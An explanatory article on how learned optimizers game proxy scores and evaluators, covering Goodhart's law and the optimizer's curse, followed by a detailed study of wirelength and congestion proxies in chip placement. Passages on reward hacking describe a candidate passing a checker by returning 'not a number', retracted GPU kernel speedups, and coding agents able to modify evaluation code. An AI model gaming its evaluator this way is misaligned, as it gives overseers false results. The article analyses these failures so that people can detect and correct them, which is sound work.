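# Proxy Objectives and Evaluator Exploits in Learned Engineering Optimization

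## How learned optimizers are scored, and two ways the score goes wrong

A learned optimizer uses machine learning to search for better designs, code or control settings. Engineers use learned optimizers to place components on computer chips, choose compiler transformations for a program, shape mechanical parts, run industrial plants and write kernels, the programs that run in parallel on a graphics processor (GPU). In each case the engineers care about a figure of merit, such as the power draw and timing of the finished chip or the time a program takes in daily service. The optimizer usually works from a proxy objective instead, a number that stands in for the figure of merit and is easier to compute. An evaluator, such as a simulator, test set or timing script, computes this number for every candidate.

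The proxy is useful because it usually correlates with the figure of merit. It fails when the score improves but the finished product stays the same or gets worse.

### The loop

Nearly all of these systems propose candidates, score them, select the best and repeat the process from those. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, is a good example because its users have described it in detail. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues, 2026), a user gives AlphaEvolve a problem statement in ordinary language, a simple starting program, and an evaluation function that AlphaEvolve cannot edit.

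*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that keeps a population of programs. A large language model writes altered versions of some of the better-scoring programs. The evaluator runs each new version and gives it a numerical score, and the higher-scoring versions become the parents of the next round.

Evaluators for engineering tasks usually also include a correctness check, which decides whether an output is valid before its speed or cost counts. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies the same system to encryption code for Google's AI chips. Each candidate must first compile, and only programs that are both correct and highly ranked go back into the database.

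A run can last several days and produce tens of thousands of programs, often thousands of lines long. No engineer reads them all, so the score is the only check on most of them.

Other learned optimizers differ mainly in how they propose candidates. A reinforcement learning system adjusts a neural network's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Best-of-n sampling, a cruder method, draws n outputs from a fixed model and keeps the one with the highest score.

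### Why the score is a stand-in

The most obvious reason to score candidates with a proxy is time. Georgiev and colleagues give each candidate a fixed time budget, for example 100 seconds. AlphaEvolve can also handle evaluations that run for hours in parallel on accelerators, whereas its predecessor FunSearch needed evaluations of about 20 minutes or less on one processor. But in a search that tries 10,000 candidates, each extra hour of evaluation per candidate adds more than a year of computing on a single machine. Slow, faithful measurements are therefore usually practical only for a handful of finalists.

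Noise can also make the score go wrong. A program's runtime varies from one run to the next, so a search that compares measured runtimes will keep some candidates that scored well by chance. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), a study of AI-driven research on systems performance, recommends smooth and deterministic scoring functions for this reason. Georgiev and colleagues likewise found that AlphaEvolve does best when the score is smooth enough to improve in small steps, and that it sometimes struggles otherwise. However, a score that makes the search work better can be a less faithful measure of performance. For example, a count of executed instructions is far steadier than a measured runtime, but it doesn't directly measure how long users wait.

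Sometimes the thing to measure does not exist yet. Nobody can measure a chip's power draw before the chip is made, or time a program on requests that customers have not sent.

### Measuring the wrong thing, and computing the score wrongly

The proxy gap is the difference between the improvement in the proxy and the improvement in the figure of merit. For example, a team might tune a sorting routine on twenty sample files and find a version that is 30% faster on those files but 5% slower on customers' files, which are longer. The proxy gap is 35 percentage points, even though every timing was accurate. A well-known proxy in chip placement is wirelength, which optimizers minimise in place of the finished chip's power and timing.

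*SpecBench* (2026) measures the problem in the sorting-file example. A coding agent repeatedly edits a program and selects edits by a public evaluation. The researchers then score the resulting program on a private evaluation that uses it in more complex ways. They count a case as reward hacking when the public speedup exceeds 1.0 times but the private speedup does not, or when the private evaluation fails outright. They also report a "hacking gap", which is the proxy improvement minus the real improvement, each relative to the baseline.

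In an evaluator exploit, by contrast, a solution scores well because of a flaw in the evaluator. Bäuerle and colleagues observed in-house users of AlphaEvolve, then followed 11 mathematicians through more than 2,300 experiments with it over three months. One problem they list is that the evaluation function can give a high score to a program that returns an unexpected type of data. For example, suppose an evaluator rejects any output whose error is greater than 0.001. A candidate that returns "not a number", the special value computers produce for operations such as zero divided by zero, would pass because every greater-than comparison with that value is false. Evaluator exploits also produced the retracted speedups of the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes GPU kernels.

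The literature often calls both failures "reward hacking", as *SpecBench* does, but they need different repairs. If someone fixes the evaluator so that it does what its author meant, an exploit's score collapses, but a proxy gap is unchanged. Closing a proxy gap requires scoring a better quantity or regularly checking results against the figure of merit. The distinction is somewhat less clear for simulators, which can use the right equations but solve them incorrectly.

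Unlike ordinary bad candidates, exploits also misdirect the search. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a single solution with an inflated score can dominate the choice of parents. Its descendants inherit the exploit, and the search then explores variations of it.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." That wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. The economist Charles Goodhart's own version, from 1975, concerned statistical regularities that break down once someone uses them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms that the usual wording does not distinguish.

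The regressional form needs only an inexact measurement. The metric equals the goal plus random noise, so selecting for a high metric also selects for high noise. Suppose someone compiles a program under 500 different settings and times one run of each build. The fastest build is probably a good one, but it probably also ran while the machine was idle. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental form because it affects every inexact metric.

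In the extremal form, the relation between metric and goal holds over the ordinary range and breaks outside it. For example, a wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds its design tolerance, so a model relating measured wind speed to damage fails in the worst storms. A simple curve fitted to data from a narrow range fails in the same way, because the higher-order terms are too small to notice within that range. A search moves straight towards the region where those terms matter. *Embedded Agency* (2019) relates the two forms to interpolation and extrapolation, and adds that the extremal form is harder to anticipate because the relation can change sharply.

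Causal Goodhart arises when acting on a system changes the relation between the metric and the goal. A planner who picks windmill sites from a map of wind speeds, then builds many windmills in one area, slows the wind that justified the choice. Manheim and Garrabrant also include cases where someone sets the metric directly without affecting the goal. A program that returns "not a number" fits that description fairly well, because it sets its own score without becoming a better program.

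The adversarial form involves another agent with its own goals. For example, a motor supplier learns that a buyer ranks motors by their efficiency at one test load, and designs motors that are excellent at that load and mediocre at every other. It is debatable whether a learned optimizer fits this description, since even a blind random search can find a loophole with no goal beyond a higher score. The description fits better when the proposer is a coding agent that can inspect and modify the evaluation infrastructure, which *Effective Harness Engineering* identifies as the case with the most acute risk.

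The forum post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the classification's "adversarial" category is too broad to be of much use and that its "regressional" category does not feel like what the original law was about. The second objection has some force, because under the regressional form alone, harder selection still improves the goal, though by less than the score indicates. But the regressional form is also the one that allows exact calculation, and it applies to every claimed improvement that comes from picking the highest-scoring candidate.

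### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave the regressional effect its name in decision analysis. Its example has three alternatives, each with a true value of zero and an unbiased estimate with a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so choosing that alternative leads to an average disappointment of 0.85. The disappointment shrinks as the true values move apart, because estimation error then decides fewer of the choices, but it shrinks more slowly than the paper first reported. A correction (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced the paper's simulated figures, raising the expected disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 when the true values are one apart.

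This result doesn't depend on a normal distribution, as the blog post *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) shows with a short proof. The proof calls the option with the highest estimate the pick and the option with the highest true value the champion. The pick's estimate is at least as high as the champion's, and the pick's true value is at most the champion's. So the pick's true value minus its estimate can't exceed the same difference for the champion, which averages zero because the estimates are unbiased. The pick's true value is therefore below its estimate on average whenever there is some chance of choosing wrongly.

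Suppose a search ranks 1,000 candidates, the size of a small optimization run, by a proxy score M = G + X, where G is a candidate's true quality and X is the proxy's error. Let G and X be independent standard normal variables (bell curves with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). M then has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal averages 3.24, so the winning proxy score averages 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6.

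How much of that is real? Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for normal variables, which with zero means reads:

E[G | M = m] = m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(X))

With equal variances the fraction is one half, so the winner's true quality is about 2.3, and the other 2.3 of its score is error that the search selected along with the quality. The pool also contained a better candidate, since the best true quality among 1,000 averages 3.24.

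How much of the winner's score reflects true quality depends on the size of the proxy's error. If the error has half the standard deviation of true quality, the winner scores about 3.6 and has a true quality of 2.9. If it has twice the standard deviation, the score rises to about 7.2, but the true quality falls to 1.4 or 1.5.

Trying more candidates slowly raises the winning score, and the error rises in proportion because, under the formula, a fixed share of that score is error. With 10,000 candidates instead of 1,000, the winner scores about 5.4 and has a true value of 2.7. The extra search finds a better candidate but also widens the overstatement.

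Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in working loops. They had Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions, four rewrites at a time, and keep a rewrite if it scored better on a small set of test items. They then scored the result on 600 items that the loop never used for selection. The loop's final score exceeded accuracy on these held-out items by 13 to 20 percentage points with 16 selection items, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. The larger selection set increased the real gain on TREC, a question-classification task, but not on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

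After the first rewrite, only 4 to 39% of proposals in their instrumented runs improved on the instruction they would replace. Loops like this can make performance worse. In Hu and Tang's model, if every proposal is slightly harmful and each round draws fresh test items, a rule that keeps any change that scores better will occasionally accept a harmful one. Real performance then drifts down, while every accepted change is logged as a gain. Bäuerle and colleagues list a similar problem with AlphaEvolve, in which runs gradually raise the score by chance without real progress.

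There are two standard corrections. One is to measure the winner again on data that wasn't used to choose it. In Hu and Tang's work, 64 such items removed the average bias, though a single estimate could still be off by about 6 points. The other, from Smith and Winkler, is to shrink each estimate towards a prior expectation, with noisier estimates shrunk more. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* explains this method for general readers. In the worked example, shrinking halves every score, which corrects the expectation but doesn't change the ranking. It can change the choice when the measurements differ in quality, for instance when one kernel has been timed once and another a hundred times.

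### Heavy tails

The reassuring parts of that example depend on the normal distribution, in which very large errors are extremely rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines heavy-tailed errors, for which the probability of extreme values falls off more slowly than any exponential. It considers the expected true value of a candidate whose proxy score exceeds some threshold, as that threshold rises without limit. If the error is independent of the true value and its tail is light enough, the expected true value also grows without limit, provided that true value has no ceiling. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavy, and heavier than that of the true value, the expected true value falls back to the average over all candidates, so selecting by the proxy does no better than picking at random.

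A proxy score is the sum of true quality and error. If the error is heavy-tailed and quality is not, an enormous score almost always comes from a single extreme error, so you can infer almost nothing about quality from it.

Suppose a search draws candidates whose true quality is standard normal, as before. The evaluator scores 999 in 1,000 of them perfectly, but for the remaining one a bug adds between 100 and 1,000 points, regardless of quality.

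| Candidates tried | Winner's score, normal error | Winner's true quality, normal error | Winner's true quality, rare huge errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

Up to about 100 candidates, the buggy evaluator is the better of the two because it is almost always exact. At 1,000 candidates, there is a 63% chance that at least one triggers the bug and is selected regardless of its quality. At 10,000, this happens almost every time. A team that tested its evaluator on a few dozen designs would probably miss the bug.

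El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, where optimizing the metric further is useless, from a strong form, where it does harm. When the errors are normally distributed, they find only a very weak effect. When the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the metric and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scorers. They derive a rough limit on how selective one can safely be under thick tails. If the proxy's correlation with the goal is 0.9, the smallest fraction one can safely keep is the top 49% of candidates; at 0.99, it is the top 14%. Safely selecting the top 1% takes a correlation of 0.99995, and picking the winner of a 1,000-candidate search is more selective still, since it keeps only the top 0.1%.

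Two studies offer evidence about which regime real proxies occupy. Gao and colleagues used the scores of one large reward model (a network trained to predict human preferences) as the true scores, trained smaller models to imitate it, and optimized against those. As optimization continued, the true score rose and then fell. As they note, independent normal error cannot produce that fall, so either the error was of another kind or another form of Goodhart's law was at work. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found scores broadly consistent with light tails, with the caveat that error and true value are probably not independent in practice.

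Both results concern models that grade text. An engineering evaluator is ordinary code, and a bug can make it return a number of any size, so it seems safer to assume its errors are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues observe that a bounded reward rules out the catastrophic case. For a GPU kernel, one natural bound is the speed that the chip's peak arithmetic rate allows, and an evaluator can reject anything faster as a measurement error.

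## Chip placement: testing wirelength and congestion costs against the finished chip

Chip placement has a proxy gap without an evaluator exploit. The scoring software computes a layout's score correctly, but a better score may not lead to a better chip. Several research groups have now taken enough layouts through to a finished design to measure whether it does.

### From netlist to routed chip

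A digital chip usually begins as code in a hardware description language such as Verilog. Logic synthesis converts the code into a netlist, which lists the components and the nets, or electrical connections, that join them. Most components are standard cells, small blocks such as logic gates. The others are macros, much larger pre-designed blocks such as memories. BlackParrot, an open-source four-core processor that researchers often use as a test case, has 220 macros and, depending on the manufacturing process, between 686,000 and 835,000 standard cells.

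Macro placement fixes the positions of the macros. Other programs then place the standard cells around them, build the network that carries the clock signal, and route the wires, first roughly (global routing) and then exactly (detailed routing). A poor macro arrangement therefore constrains every later step.

Engineers judge the result by its power, performance and area, or PPA. They usually express performance as slack, the time a signal has to spare when it travels from one storage element to the next within one clock period. If the clock period is 1.3 nanoseconds and a signal needs 1.4, the slack is −0.1 nanoseconds. Worst negative slack (WNS) is the slack of the latest signal, which limits how fast the chip can run. Total negative slack (TNS) sums the slack at every endpoint where a signal arrives late, so it indicates how much timing repair remains. For both, values closer to zero are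 better.

Even after routing, these figures are estimates that design tools make before the chip is manufactured, but Google and its critics both treat them as ground truth. They are slow to obtain, and *PPAPlace* (Chen and Han, 2026) reports an average of 3.7 hours per layout to reach the end of detailed routing on ten fairly small circuits.

### Half-perimeter wirelength and the proxy cost

The usual shortcut is half-perimeter wirelength, or HPWL. For each net, draw the smallest rectangle that contains all the points the net connects, and add the rectangle's width to its height. HPWL is the sum over all nets:

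HPWL = Σ over nets of [(max x − min x) + (max y − min y)]

A net that joins points at (0, 0), (30, 10) and (20, 40) has a bounding rectangle 30 wide and 40 high, so it contributes 70 to the half-perimeter wirelength (HPWL). If wires can only run horizontally and vertically, as they mostly do on chips, 70 is also the least wire that could join those three points. For nets with more points, HPWL can be lower than the least wire needed. Computing HPWL takes a fraction of a second, and gradient-descent placers can use a smooth approximation of it.

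Google's AlphaChip, a reinforcement learning system for macro placement, uses a broader cost. Google researchers introduced the method in a 2020 preprint, described it in *Nature* in 2021, and released an open-source implementation called Circuit Training in 2022. The system divides the chip's area into a grid and groups the standard cells into clusters. An agent places the macros one at a time at the centres of grid squares, and then a separate procedure positions the clusters. The software computes the cost only after both steps are finished, and the agent's reward is the negative of that cost.

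Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2025), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, ran Circuit Training with this formula:

proxy cost = wirelength + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

Density rises when components crowd into the same area, and congestion estimates how much of the available routing space the wires will need. The software's default weight for density was 1.0, and Cheng and colleagues lowered it to 0.5 on the advice of Google engineers.

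In the 2020 preprint, the Google team justified the proxy mainly by speed. A reinforcement learning agent needs a very large number of examples, and running commercial design tools on each one would take far too long. The team therefore wanted a reward that is quick to compute and still positively correlated with the tools' results. Other researchers can check that correlation.

### How to test a placement proxy

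To test the proxy, you run different layouts of the same netlist through the same design flow to the end of routing, then compare the proxy's ranking of the layouts with their ranking on the final metrics. Cheng and colleagues' flow reads in each macro placement, discards any existing standard-cell positions, and leaves the rest to Cadence's commercial tool, so every layout gets the same treatment after macro placement.

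The layouts should come from several methods, including some that did not use the proxy. Layouts from a single optimizer may all share the features that the proxy scores too highly, and comparing them would then not reveal the error.

Rank correlations suit this test because an optimizer only needs to determine which of two layouts is better. Kendall's rank correlation is the number of layout pairs that the two measures order the same way, minus the number they order differently, divided by the total number of pairs. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and −1 means the order is exactly reversed. Spearman's rank correlation is the ordinary correlation computed on ranks.

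A proxy's accuracy matters most at the top of its ranking, because a search keeps only its best-scoring layouts. A proxy may easily separate terrible layouts from decent ones and still be useless for choosing between two good ones. True differences are also smallest among the top layouts, and the optimizer's curse is most severe there.

Cheng and colleagues tested the proxy cost on 30 layouts that Circuit Training had produced for Ariane, a processor core with 133 macros. All 30 had a proxy cost below 1.0. They used ASAP7, an open research kit that imitates a 7-nanometre process. The proxy cost had a Kendall correlation of 0.40 with wire length after routing and 0.32 with power, but only 0.09 with total slack and 0.05 with worst slack.

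A correlation of 0.09 means the proxy orders about 55% of pairs of layouts correctly. With 30 layouts, an uninformative proxy would typically have a correlation within about 0.13 of zero, so the two timing results are indistinguishable from no relationship. The wirelength and power results probably reflect real relationships.

If proxy cost and total slack are both normally distributed, a Kendall correlation of 0.09 between them corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.14. The layout with the best proxy cost out of 1,000 would then have a total slack about 0.46 standard deviations better than average. Running the full flow on two random layouts and keeping the better one would do slightly better, with a gain of 0.56 standard deviations.

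### BlackParrot, worked through

Cheng and colleagues also compared methods. For BlackParrot in NanGate45 (NG45), an open kit for an older 45-nanometre process, with a target clock period of 1.3 nanoseconds, they obtained layouts from six sources:

| Source of the layout | Proxy cost | Total slack (ns) | Worst slack (ps) | Routed wire (m) | Power (mW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | −3012.8 | −230 | 28.9 | 4512 |
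| AlphaChip, pre-trained by Google | 0.970 | −1486.5 | −230 | 33.2 | 4569 |
| Cadence's commercial placer | 1.024 | −356.2 | −144 | 23.1 | 4429 |
| AlphaChip, trained from scratch | 1.057 | −1203.4 | −205 | 47.8 | 4822 |
| RePlAce, an academic placer | 1.151 | −868.0 | −191 | 26.9 | 4485 |
| Human expert | 1.263 | −321.9 | −97 | 25.9 | 4470 |

Simulated annealing is a classical search that makes random changes to a layout and accepts some bad ones early on to avoid getting stuck. It minimised the same proxy cost as AlphaChip and found the lowest value of the six, but its layout had the worst total slack. The human layout had the worst proxy cost and the best slack. If worst slack sets the limit on clock speed, the human layout could run at about 716 megahertz and the annealed one at about 654.

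Six layouts make 15 pairs, and the proxy puts 13 of them in the wrong order. In the two correct pairs, the Cadence layout beats RePlAce's and the one from AlphaChip trained from scratch. The proxy's Kendall correlation with total slack is −0.73.

Of the three cost terms, wirelength is weakly useful on its own. It orders eight of the 15 pairs correctly and five wrongly, with two ties. Density orders 14 pairs wrongly, and congestion 13. These two terms also make up most of the total cost, since wirelength contributes only 0.054 of annealing's 0.878.

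The most important comparison is between the human and annealed layouts. Both have a wirelength cost of 0.054, but the annealed layout has lower density and congestion costs. Any positive weights will therefore favour the annealed layout, even though its total negative slack is more than nine times the human layout's.

Congestion matters a great deal if the wires don't fit, but the congestion cost can mislead because it rewards further reductions after congestion has stopped being a problem. Cheng and colleagues report that on the large designs, the human layouts and those from pre-trained AlphaChip both finished routing with no rule violations or with very similar numbers of them, even though AlphaChip's congestion cost was lower.

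### Where the pattern is weaker

BlackParrot at 45 nanometres is the most extreme example. The table below gives the same count for five more of the study's nine combinations of design and process. MemPool Group is a larger design with 324 macros, and GF12 is a commercial 12-nanometre process from GlobalFoundries.

| Design and process | Pairs ordered wrongly, of 15 |
|---|---|
| BlackParrot, NG45 | 13 |
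| Ariane, ASAP7 | 10 |
| Ariane, GF12 | 10, with 2 ties |
| MemPool Group, GF12 | 9 |
| MemPool Group, NG45 | 8 |
| BlackParrot, GF12 | 7 |

A coin toss would get seven or eight pairs wrong on average, so in the bottom rows the proxy is roughly uninformative about total slack. Even the result with 13 wrong pairs could be due to chance. If the proxy's order had nothing to do with slack, a result that bad would occur about once in 36 tries, so the chance of at least one among the study's nine designs is roughly one in five.

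The proxy misjudges human layouts more consistently. In four of the six rows, the human layout has the worst proxy cost but the best total slack (tied for best in one row). For BlackParrot in GF12, five of the seven pairs that the proxy ranks incorrectly involve the human layout, and it ranks eight of the ten other pairs correctly. So on that design, the proxy may compare automatically placed layouts fairly well but miss something that human designers do.

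Some of the study's results show closer agreement between the proxy and timing. Cheng and colleagues trained Circuit Training nine times on Ariane in ASAP7 to see how much its results vary. In 31 of the 36 pairs of layouts, the one with the lower proxy cost has the better total slack, and the layout with the lowest cost also has the best slack. This is hard to reconcile with the correlation of 0.09 in the set of 30, which came from the same method on the same design. Ten annealing runs gave an intermediate result, with 29 of 45 pairs in the right order. But choosing the run with the lowest cost would have gained nothing, since its total slack was −95.7 nanoseconds against an average of −93.7. The proxy probably has some real relationship with timing within a single method, but one too weak to measure reliably with a few dozen runs.

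The final metrics were also noisy across these repeated runs. The proxy cost of the nine Circuit Training runs ranged only from 0.934 to 0.965, while total slack ranged from −59.9 to −355.0. Three of those runs used the same random seed and ended with total slacks of −164.1, −228.0 and −355.0. In another experiment, changing the seed in a preliminary step that groups standard cells moved the worst slack from around −100 picoseconds to −398 in one case out of five. A team that compares two layouts by running each once can easily mistake a chance difference for a better layout.

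Power follows routed wirelength more closely than timing does. In BlackParrot on both processes, and in MemPool Group at 45 nanometres, ranking the six layouts by routed wirelength gives exactly the same order as ranking them by power. Longer wires hold more charge, so charging and discharging them takes more power. Cheng and colleagues conclude that relying on the proxy cost is "not a sound physical design strategy". Their evidence supports this for timing, but minimising wire still seems reasonable for power, although power differs by only about 9% between the best and worst of the six layouts on BlackParrot at 45 nanometres.

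### ChiPBench

One group's tests of one system might not be representative. *Benchmarking End-To-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2024) introduced a wider test called ChiPBench, with 20 circuits ranging from a few hundred cells to more than 850,000. The macro placement results come from only eight of these circuits, because the others contain no macros.

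Many earlier benchmarks stored circuits in a simplified format that left out information later tools need, so researchers using them could compute wirelength but could not route the chip. This partly explains why wirelength became the standard score. To measure the real outcome, Wang and colleagues instead started from the Verilog code and ran every stage with OpenROAD, an open-source set of chip design tools.

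They tested six algorithms. Simulated annealing and the evolutionary method WireMask-EA are black-box searches. DREAMPlace and AutoDMP, which tunes DREAMPlace's settings, use gradients. MaskPlace and ChiPFormer use reinforcement learning. MaskPlace treats the layout as an image and learns where to put each macro to keep wirelength short, while ChiPFormer learns from a stored collection of earlier placements.

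HPWL predicted wire length after routing very well, with an ordinary correlation of 0.92, but the correlation between the macros' HPWL and timing slack was only −0.19. Longer wires ought to go with lower slack, so a useful proxy would have a correlation close to −1. Wirelength accounts for less than 4% of the variation in slack (the square of −0.19).

Chen and Han cite an even weaker figure from ChiPBench, −0.08 for worst slack, and add that all six algorithms produced worse PPA than Hier-RTLMP, OpenROAD's macro placer. Methods such as AutoDMP and MaskPlace can have the best intermediate scores and still produce a worse finished design than a standard tool. As well as wirelength, Hier-RTLMP considers the hierarchy of the original design and the way data flows between blocks, both of which are largely lost in a bare list of nets.

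The exact correlations may depend on the version of the benchmark. The abstract of the NeurIPS 2025 version, *Benchmarking End-To-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), lists neural processors, which the 2024 set lacked, among the circuits. Wang, Geng and colleagues reach the same conclusion as before, and now attribute the poor results partly to "regularity and dataflow", which placers tend to overlook. Regularity means orderly arrangement, such as macros in aligned rows, and neither HPWL nor the proxy cost rewards it. Regularity might also be what the human experts contributed on BlackParrot, though nobody has tested that directly.

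### Why less wire can mean a slower chip

Half-perimeter wirelength (HPWL) weights all nets equally, but worst slack depends only on the slowest path. A placer can therefore reduce HPWL by shortening thousands of nets whose signals already arrive early, even if it lengthens the few that limit the clock speed.

In this example with invented numbers, a chip has 1,000 nets and a clock period of 1.0 nanosecond. On its slowest path, the gates take 0.70 nanoseconds, and one wire adds 0.2 nanoseconds times the square of its length in millimetres. Delay in a plain wire grows with the square of its length because a longer wire has both more resistance and more capacitance. Designers insert amplifying cells to reduce this effect. In the first layout, that wire is 1.0 millimetre long and the other 999 nets average 0.100 millimetres. The second layout shortens the other nets to an average of 0.095 millimetres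 by packing them more tightly, but this lengthens the wire on the slowest path to 1.5 millimetres.

| | Total wire (mm) | Delay on slowest path (ns) | Slack (ns) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layout | 100.9 | 0.90 | +0.10 |
| Second layout | 96.4 | 1.15 | −0.15 |

The second layout uses more than 4% less wire but misses its clock target because the placer adds up all the wire and ignores which nets the slow paths run through. No measurement error or bug is involved. Calculating wirelength more exactly would not help, nor would modeling routing more precisely if the placer still ignored those nets.

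Total slack is also a sum, but only over late endpoints, so shortening the thousands of nets that a wirelength optimizer can most easily improve doesn't change it either. An old remedy is to give nets on slow paths a higher weight in the wirelength sum. DREAMPlace 4.0 does this using timing estimates made before routing. The weighted sum is a better proxy in principle, but it depends on correctly predicting which paths will be slow.

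### Google's reply

Cheng and colleagues had reached similar conclusions in a 2023 conference paper, and *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) answered it on Google's behalf. Most of its objections concern the reinforcement learning. It says the critics skipped pre-training, used far less computing power, and stopped training too soon. Those points matter for whether AlphaChip beats annealing, but they have little bearing on the proxy, because more training only lowers the proxy cost, and lowering a poorly correlated cost does not necessarily produce better chips.

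In Cheng and colleagues' later comparison, which system won more cases depended on whether they were scored by proxy cost or by timing. Annealing reached a lower proxy cost than pre-trained AlphaChip in six of nine cases, but AlphaChip had the better total slack in six of nine.

Two of Google's arguments bear on the proxy. Goldie and colleagues reject the conference paper's correlation study as flawed, and they object to its use of older processes. On chips below 10 nanometres, manufacturers typically print a layer in several passes, which causes congestion at lower densities. The density and congestion terms in AlphaChip's cost may therefore need adjusting for older processes, where crowding does less harm. This is a fair objection to the original correlation study, which used Ariane at 45 nanometres, and the difference in process could explain some of the BlackParrot result. It can't explain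 why the annealed layout scores better than the human one under any positive weights.

Cheng and colleagues responded in their updated assessment with tests in ASAP7, more training and Google's own pre-trained model. The correlations of 0.09 and 0.05 with slack come from the ASAP7 tests. The proxy tracked routed wirelength better there than in the 45-nanometre study, and worst slack less well. But ASAP7 is an academic imitation of a 7-nanometre process, and the weights might suit Google's real one better. Outsiders can't settle this because the only test case Google has published lacks the timing data needed for a full run through routing.

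Goldie and colleagues report that Google used 10 AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e, one of its AI chips, then 15 in the v5p and 25 in the Trillium generation, as well as seven in Axion, a general-purpose processor. They also report that in a blind internal comparison in May 2020, AlphaChip beat one leading commercial placer 13 to 4, with three ties, and another 15 to 1, with four ties. Licence terms prevent Google from publishing the details.

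In September 2024, *Nature* published an addendum to the original article, after an investigation that Goldie and colleagues say was resolved entirely in their favour. According to Cheng and colleagues, the addendum clarifies the methods and mentions that engineers have used AlphaChip in production on blocks with more than 500 macros.

This is good evidence that a search driven by the proxy cost can find layouts that experienced engineers accept, but weaker evidence that the proxy ranks layouts correctly, because the engineers had a say after the search finished. Goldie and colleagues write that it took a long time to win the chip team's trust, even after AlphaChip was beating human experts on the metrics. For their own experiments on a block of the TPU v6, they report slack as well as wirelength. In one, a change to a preparatory step cut wirelength from 5,176 to 5,133 but left total slack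 slightly worse, at −2.583 instead of −2.466. The differences are probably too small to mean much, but reporting both measures shows that Google also looks at timing when judging a change, which makes a weak proxy much less dangerous.

### Placers that aim at timing

The obvious fix is to optimize something closer to the finished chip, but each further stage of the design flow takes more time, so one must decide how far down the flow to measure. Chen and Han tested this by varying the settings of OpenROAD's macro placer to make 20 layouts for each of ten ChiPBench circuits. They ran all 200 layouts to the end of detailed routing and recorded the timing at each stage. The table shows the average Spearman correlation with the final worst slack.

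| Measurement | Correlation with final worst slack | Hours per layout |
|---|---|---|
| HPWL | −0.03 | under 0.01 |
| Timing before the clock network exists | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Timing after the clock network | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Timing after global routing | 0.86 | 0.20 |
| Timing after detailed routing | 1 by definition | 3.7 |

The jump in correlation at global routing is large and consistent, with no circuit below 0.78. The correlation with timing after the clock network ranged from 0.83 on one circuit to −0.31 on another. With 20 layouts per circuit, chance alone could shift an individual correlation by about 0.2, but the averages over ten circuits are much steadier. All the layouts came from the same placer, so the correlations could differ for a wider mix, where HPWL might be better at separating good layouts from bad ones.

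The second row is a problem for several recent systems because timing estimates at that stage were no more trustworthy than wirelength, though they sound more so. LaMPlace, a placer that learns to predict timing, gets its main training data after standard-cell placement but before the clock network and routing exist. The evaluation script in *Coarse-to-Fine Macro Placement via Evolutionary Search and Critical Macro Tuning* (2026) likewise places the standard cells, estimates the wires' electrical properties from the placement, and reports slack and power without routing anything. If Chen and Han's result carries over, an improvement in those slack figures is weak evidence that the finished chip will be better.

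Chen and Han's own system, PPAPlace, trains a neural network to predict a layout's timing after global routing. One part of the network processes the connections between macros, and another processes a 64-by-64 map of cell, pin and wire density. Because every step is differentiable, Chen and Han can compute how moving each cell would change the predicted slack. They use these gradients to steer DREAMPlace during placement and to adjust the macros in finished layouts. On five circuits not used in training, they report that worst slack improved by 22% and total slack by 51% over Hier-RTLMP, without worsening power or routability.

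The predictor is also a proxy, and it still puts about one pair in three in the wrong order. Its Kendall correlation was 0.31, up from 0.13 when the same network trained on timing from before routing. Following its gradients also moves layouts away from the ones it trained on, and its predictions become least reliable there, as in the extremal form of Goodhart's law. Chen and Han's gains are encouraging because they hold up on new circuits despite these problems, but a team that used the method would still need to route its final candidate layouts.

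GOALPlace (Agnesina and colleagues, abstract in SIGDA's *2025 International Symposium on Physical Design (ISPD) Table of Content*, 2025) takes a more modest approach. It uses a commercial-style tool's finished, routed layouts to learn how densely cells should sit in each area, then has the placer aim for that density. This target replaces the general penalty on crowding, the term that went wrong on BlackParrot.

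*See it to Place it* (2026) still uses wirelength, with a vision-language model proposing macro placements and an evolutionary search selecting among them by HPWL. The paper defends this choice by arguing that macro placement comes early, that final PPA would mix its quality with the effects of later choices, and that many academic benchmarks lack the files for timing analysis. The second point has some merit for a scientific comparison of placers, given how much slack varied between Cheng and colleagues' repeated runs. It is less persuasive for someone who wants a working chip, because the later steps will happen anyway. The researchers also ran four designs through detailed routing, with three seeds for most results, and they note that the same search could use timing scores where they are available.

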